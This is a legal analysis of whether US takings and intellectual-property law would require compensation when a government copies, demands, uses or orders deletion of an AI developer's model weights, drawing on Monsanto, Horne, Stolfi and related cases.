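If an agency copied a copyrighted weights file without permission, it would infringe the developer's right to control copying, but the developer would still own the copyright. The developer could keep licensing the model and could sue other infringers, so its loss might be little more than the fee the agency should have paid. If the government instead took the exclusive rights themselves, it would decide who could copy the model and could even forbid the developer to do so. The developer would then lose the entire value of its copyright.

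Under the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases* provision (section 1498), a copyright owner can sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" when the federal government, or a contractor acting with its authorisation and consent, infringes the copyright. This is the only action the owner can bring, so it cannot get an injunction. It generally cannot recover for infringement that occurred more than three years before it sued. The section also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, which might matter if the agency copied the weights from a data centre abroad.

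A developer could be better off suing under section 1498 than under the Takings Clause. It would have to prove that it owned a valid copyright and that the government infringed it, but not that copyright is constitutional property or that the copying was a taking.

Section 1498 does not apply to the states. After a state university put a photographer's aerial picture of Houston on its website without permission, the photographer brought a takings claim. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2021 that infringement alone is not a per se taking.

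If the federal government took the copyright itself, section 1498 would probably not apply either, because it covers only infringement. The developer would have to rely on the Takings Clause, and courts have not settled whether that clause protects copyright. In *Thaler*, the D.C. Circuit called copyright "fundamentally a property right created by Congress". A developer would cite this to show that copyright is property, but the government could argue that Congress may set the limits of a right it created. Courts have considered that argument most fully in patent cases.

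### Patents as "public franchises"

Patents are poorly suited to protecting weights. An applicant must define an invention precisely, and Musser explains that the law excludes abstract ideas, such as a description of a new algorithm or model architecture. Most progress in AI comes instead from better data, more computing power and know-how. A developer might be able to patent a specific training technique, but would have to publish it, and the patent would not give the developer ownership of the weights.

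Even a valid patent might not be "private property" under the Takings Clause. In *James v. Campbell* (1882), the Supreme Court said that a patent confers "exclusive property", which the government cannot use without just compensation. It repeated the point in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Neither statement is binding, because the Court found the patent in *Campbell* invalid, and *Horne* concerned a taking of raisins, not patents.

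*Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018) supports the opposite view. Congress had let the Patent Office cancel patents that it should not have issued, and a patent owner argued that only a court could take away private property. The Supreme Court disagreed, calling a patent a "public franchise", a right that exists only because a statute grants it. But it warned that its decision did not mean patents fall outside the Takings Clause.

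The Federal Circuit, which hears most patent appeals, has avoided deciding whether patents are private property under the Takings Clause. In *Zoltek v. United States* (2006), it held that a patent owner could not bring a takings claim over the federal government's infringement. The full court abrogated that decision in 2012 on other grounds. In *Golden v. United States* (2020), the Federal Circuit again held that patent owners can sue over such infringement only under section 1498, which covers patents as well as copyrights.

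Scholars also disagree about whether patents are private property under the Takings Clause. Feldman argues that they are not, and observes that the Constitution requires compensation only for "private property", while its guarantee of due process covers "property" in general. Others cite *Horne* to argue that they are. Dolbow (2026), in *The Public Franchise Tradition as a Limit on Patent Takings*, argues that even if the clause protects patents, it protects them only narrowly. In the nineteenth century, a franchise was typically a government grant of the right to, for example, build a bridge or run a ferry. Dolbow finds that the Supreme Court read such grants strictly and let governments regulate in ways that reduced their value without paying compensation. By that standard, courts could dismiss almost every patent takings claim. If they treated copyright the same way, a developer that established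 a copyright in its weights would gain little constitutional protection from it.

Trade secrets have the clearest Supreme Court authority as constitutional property, even though a single leak can destroy them. In *Monsanto*, the Court held that the Takings Clause protects them. It has not held the same for patents or copyrights, which last for a fixed term no matter how many people know their contents. The government also cannot easily call a trade secret a public franchise, because state law recognised such secrets without any federal grant. And section 1498 does not cover trade secrets, so it does not replace the constitutional claim as it does for patents. A developer that keeps its weights on guarded servers can rely on these arguments, but one that has published them can probably rely only on its licence.

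## What a developer can reasonably expect the government to leave alone

A developer that proves its weights are a trade secret has shown only that it owns something the government could take. Whether the government has taken it often depends on what the developer had good reason to expect. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court found this part of the *Penn Central* test so "overwhelming" for some of Monsanto's data that it did not weigh the other two factors.

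### Monsanto's three periods

The Court sorted Monsanto's data by the date on which the company gave them to the government.

Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide statute did not address whether officials could use or publish health and safety data. A separate law, the Trade Secrets Act, made it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, but the Court held that this did not guarantee confidentiality. Pesticides had long attracted public concern and regulation, so a company should have foreseen that the government might favour disclosure, and using or publishing data submitted in that period was not a taking.

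From then until 30 September 1978, a company could mark its data as trade secrets. If EPA agreed that they were, it could neither publish the data nor use them to judge a competitor's application. The Court held that this "explicit governmental guarantee" created a reasonable expectation. Breaking the guarantee would be a taking, unless arbitration under the statute fully compensated the company for its loss.

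After that, the amended statute told companies how EPA could use and disclose their data. A company that still submitted data in exchange for permission to sell had no takings claim, as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

Justice O'Connor disagreed about the first period. She pointed out that the Trade Secrets Act carried criminal penalties, while the 1972 provision set none unless the official intended to defraud. It is hard to see why only the weaker provision created an expectation. But no other justice voted for her view, so a developer that gives the government a secret without an express promise takes a real risk.

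### A licence that requires the weights

Suppose a lab trains a model in 2025, when it can sell access without a licence. In 2027 Congress requires a licence, and each applicant must give a federal agency a copy of its model's weights.

If the statute warns that the agency may share the weights with other companies, the lab is in the position Monsanto was in after 1978. It can submit the weights on those terms or stay out of the market. Having paid for the training in 2025 may not help the lab, because the Court looked at the law in force when Monsanto submitted its data, not when it did the research.

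If the statute guarantees secrecy and Congress repeals the guarantee in 2029, the weights submitted while the guarantee was in force resemble the data from Monsanto's middle period. The government would owe compensation for later releasing them if the lab had marked them as a trade secret when it submitted them.

If the statute does not address secrecy, the ruling on pre-1972 data favours the government. Musser suggests that legislators could deliberately avoid promising secrecy for this reason, but notes that scholars disagree about how much protection this would give them. The lab could reply that AI lacks the pesticide industry's long history of regulation.

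If the lab never applied for a licence and federal agents copied the weights from its servers under a new statute, none of the three periods would fit, because each concerned data that a company had chosen to submit in return for permission to sell. The government would have to argue that the lab should have expected the seizure itself. That would be much harder, because the Supreme Court said in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that even people who expect regulation do not expect the government to take away their belongings.

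### Giving up property for permission to trade

The licence example assumes that the lab has a real choice. Monsanto argued that it had none, because the government was making it give up property to get a valuable benefit. Lawyers call this an unconstitutional condition.

The Court answered that Monsanto had not disputed the government's power to regulate pesticides, and that companies must accept such restrictions in order to do business in a civilised community. Monsanto had also kept expanding its research and submitting data after 1978. A company that valued secrecy more than American sales could choose to sell only abroad.

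That last option might not exist for an AI developer. A lab could serve foreign customers without a licence if the statute covered only domestic sales. If it also covered training or possession, the lab would have to leave the country or give up the model.

*Horne* narrowed the Court's answer. A federal programme required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year, for little or no payment. The government argued that the growers got the right to sell the rest in return. The Court replied that selling produce in interstate commerce is not a special benefit that the government may "hold hostage", a phrase quoted in the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* filed by PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* because that case involved hazardous substances, and raisins are not dangerous.

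After *Horne*, a licence condition is safest from a takings challenge when the product is dangerous and the government asks for information about the danger. A requirement to submit the results of tests on whether a model can help build biological weapons would fit *Monsanto* well. A requirement to hand over the weights so that other companies could run them looks more like the raisin programme in *Horne*, since the government would be demanding the product. A requirement to let an agency run its own tests on the weights falls between the two, and would be easier to defend if the agency had to delete its copy afterwards.

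### Tobacco recipes in Massachusetts

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts law that required them to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, struck the law down. Musser describes this as the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

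The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Bruce Selya thought publication was a per se taking because it destroyed the secret completely. He saw "no principled reason" not to apply the total-wipeout rule to trade secrets. Judge Juan Torruella would have limited that rule to land, but he found that the law failed the Penn Central test.

The result helps a developer more than the reasoning does. The companies won even though tobacco is heavily regulated and kills its users, so it is hard to argue that danger and regulation always defeat a takings claim. But neither judge's theory had a majority, and courts outside New England don't have to follow the decision.

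### Drug prices in Oregon

The Ninth Circuit reached a different result in August 2025. A 2018 Oregon law requires drug makers to explain certain price increases of 10% or more. The state posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020, companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, and Oregon had not published any of them. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, argued that every use of the public-interest exception would be a taking.

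In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), Judge Lucy Koh wrote for the court that trade secrets were property under Oregon law. But she declined to treat their disclosure as a per se taking, because *Monsanto* had used the *Penn Central* factors, the rule that a total loss of value is a per se taking came from a case about land, and some disclosures might leave part of a secret's value intact.

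On expectations, Koh reasoned that Congress had regulated drugs since 1906 and that several states now required price transparency. Oregon's own trade secret statute had included a public-interest exception since 1987. Koh therefore compared a drug maker that sold in Oregon under the 2018 law to Monsanto after 1978. Koh acknowledged that *Horne* gave PhRMA some support, but thought drugs were much closer to pesticides than to raisins.

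The other two factors did not help PhRMA either. If a secret was a compilation of data, the state might publish only part of it and leave the rest valuable. Koh also saw the law as an ordinary adjustment of economic benefits and burdens, not a physical invasion.

Judge Carlos Bea agreed that the takings claim failed, but he relied only on Oregon's long-standing public-interest exception, which made it unreasonable to expect absolute protection there. He did not adopt the argument about regulated industries. A developer in a state without such an exception could distinguish Bea's reasoning more easily than Koh's. The government might reply that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has a broader exception, for otherwise lawful activity by a government body. The developer would then have to rely on state law, as Monsanto did.

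*Stolfi* is less damaging to a takings claim over weights than it first appears. PhRMA challenged the exception on its face, so it had to show that practically every disclosure would be a taking. Koh repeatedly left open the possibility that a challenge over a particular secret could succeed. A state that published a model's complete weights also could not argue that it had withheld the valuable part.

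The decision also does not bind the courts that would hear most claims for compensation from the federal government. Appeals from the Court of Federal Claims go to the Federal Circuit, which ruled against a mining company in *Reoforce v. United States* (2017) but held that an owner does not automatically give up Fifth Amendment rights by entering a highly regulated industry.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

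PhRMA asked the Supreme Court on 20 February 2026 to review the Oregon decision. The case is now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, after a new state official. One of the petition's two questions is whether companies in highly regulated industries "categorically" lack reasonable expectations in their trade secrets. That wording overstates Koh's holding, which was only that not every disclosure would upset such expectations. The takings blog inversecondemnation makes a better criticism by calling the reasoning a "bootstrap rationale", because a government can justify more regulation by pointing to the regulation it has already imposed.

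xAI, which was then challenging California's training-data law, filed a brief supporting PhRMA on 26 March. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) repeats the company's argument that forced disclosure is a per se taking, and warns that the Oregon decision is already spreading to AI. In xAI's own case, California had argued that although generative AI is new, the company "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny".

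The brief is less convincing about *Monsanto*. xAI points out that the Court found reasonable expectations even though pesticide makers had been regulated for decades. But the Court based those expectations on the 1972 guarantee, and it treated the history of regulation as a reason to reject the claim for the earlier data.

The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026) shows that Oregon initially waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response on 30 March. On 22 June the Court asked for the federal government's views, according to *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026). The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, gives such advice in only about a dozen cases a term. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to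 Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) cites an estimate that the Court eventually hears 70% to 75% of those cases. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which wants the Court to reverse.

As of early December 2026, the Court does not appear to have decided whether to hear the case. The government has its own interest in the answer, because it would be the defendant if a federal agency took a developer's weights.

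### Is frontier AI "highly regulated"?

A government defending a demand for weights could cite several warnings of regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing powerful models. That October President Biden ordered developers to report who held the weights of such models and how the weights were protected. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the most advanced closed weights. California enacted its training-data law in September 2024 and, a year later, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety information. A company that trained a frontier model in 2025 could hardly have expected to avoid regulation entirely.

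The developer could answer that much of this did not last. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in September 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in May the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the export rule. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, which gives them reason to expect secrecy. PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* asserts that AI is neither "highly regulated" nor "longstanding". By comparison, Congress passed its first insecticide law in 1910, more than sixty years before the promise that protected Monsanto.

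The developer has the better argument about weights, though not about everything else. Koh herself wrote that expectations depend on the particular secret and on how the law has treated similar information. By the end of 2025 a lab had good reason to expect to have to disclose safety practices and summaries of its data, but none of the measures above required it to give its weights to the government or a competitor. Its position will weaken for later models if legislatures start demanding weights, because a lab that begins training after such a law takes effect will have had notice.

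### Weights copied for secret government use

Suppose an agency copies a lab's weights and runs the model for its own work, but guards the weights as carefully as the lab does, so the lab's competitors learn nothing.

The lab has a strong quotation from *Monsanto*, where the Court said an owner loses its property interest in secret data once others "are allowed to use those data". An agency using the weights is plainly one of those others. The lab could also cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court found a per se taking because California let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, even though the farmers kept their land and could exclude everyone else.

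The government would answer that, under *Monsanto*, a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors, and government use that stays secret leaves that advantage largely intact. O'Connor likewise distinguished an agency's internal use of Monsanto's data from publication, since internal use would not harm the company's position in foreign markets. *Cedar Point* involved people walking onto land, and Koh's opinion limits that kind of per se rule to physical acquisitions.

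The lab should probably win if the agency would otherwise have bought access to the model. The lab would have lost a customer, along with its power to refuse that customer or set the terms. It would have lost much less if the agency used its copy only to check the model's safety. The Court in *Monsanto* repeated the rule that a taking consists of what the owner loses, not what the government gains. Even a winning lab might therefore receive something close to the price of a licence, rather than the value of its technology, if the weights stayed secret.

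### A ban on keeping a dangerous model

A law could instead require a lab to delete a model that the government considered too dangerous for anyone to possess. The lab would lose the model entirely, but the government would not acquire a copy it could run.

The closest comparison may be *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). In 2018 a federal agency classified bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster, as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The Federal Circuit held that the owners had no takings claim because their title had never included a secure right to keep the devices. When they bought them, federal law already banned most private possession of machine guns, and the agency had authority to interpret that ban.

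The Supreme Court ruled in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that bump stocks are not machine guns. That ruling undermines the result in *McCutchen*, but not necessarily the principle that a valid ban limits what a later buyer acquires. The principle would defeat a takings claim by a lab that trained a prohibited model after the ban took effect, but not a claim by a lab that trained the model in 2025, when no comparable federal ban on possessing model weights existed.

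For the older model, the government would need a different limit on title. *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the source of the total-wipeout rule, allows a state to prohibit without compensation what its nuisance law already made unlawful. The Court's example was a nuclear plant found to stand on an earthquake fault, which its owner never had a right to run there. The same principle might cover a model that could not be kept without a serious risk of mass casualties, but the government would need evidence about that model, not just a general fear of AI.

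In *Lucas*, the Court also warned that an owner of personal property should know that new regulation "might even render his property economically worthless". Musser adds that governments need not always pay for property taken in an emergency, and that states have traditionally had more freedom when they protect public health. A narrow ban on a model shown to be capable of mass harm would therefore have a good chance of being upheld without compensation. The government's case would be much weaker if it made the lab delete its copy but kept one for its own use.
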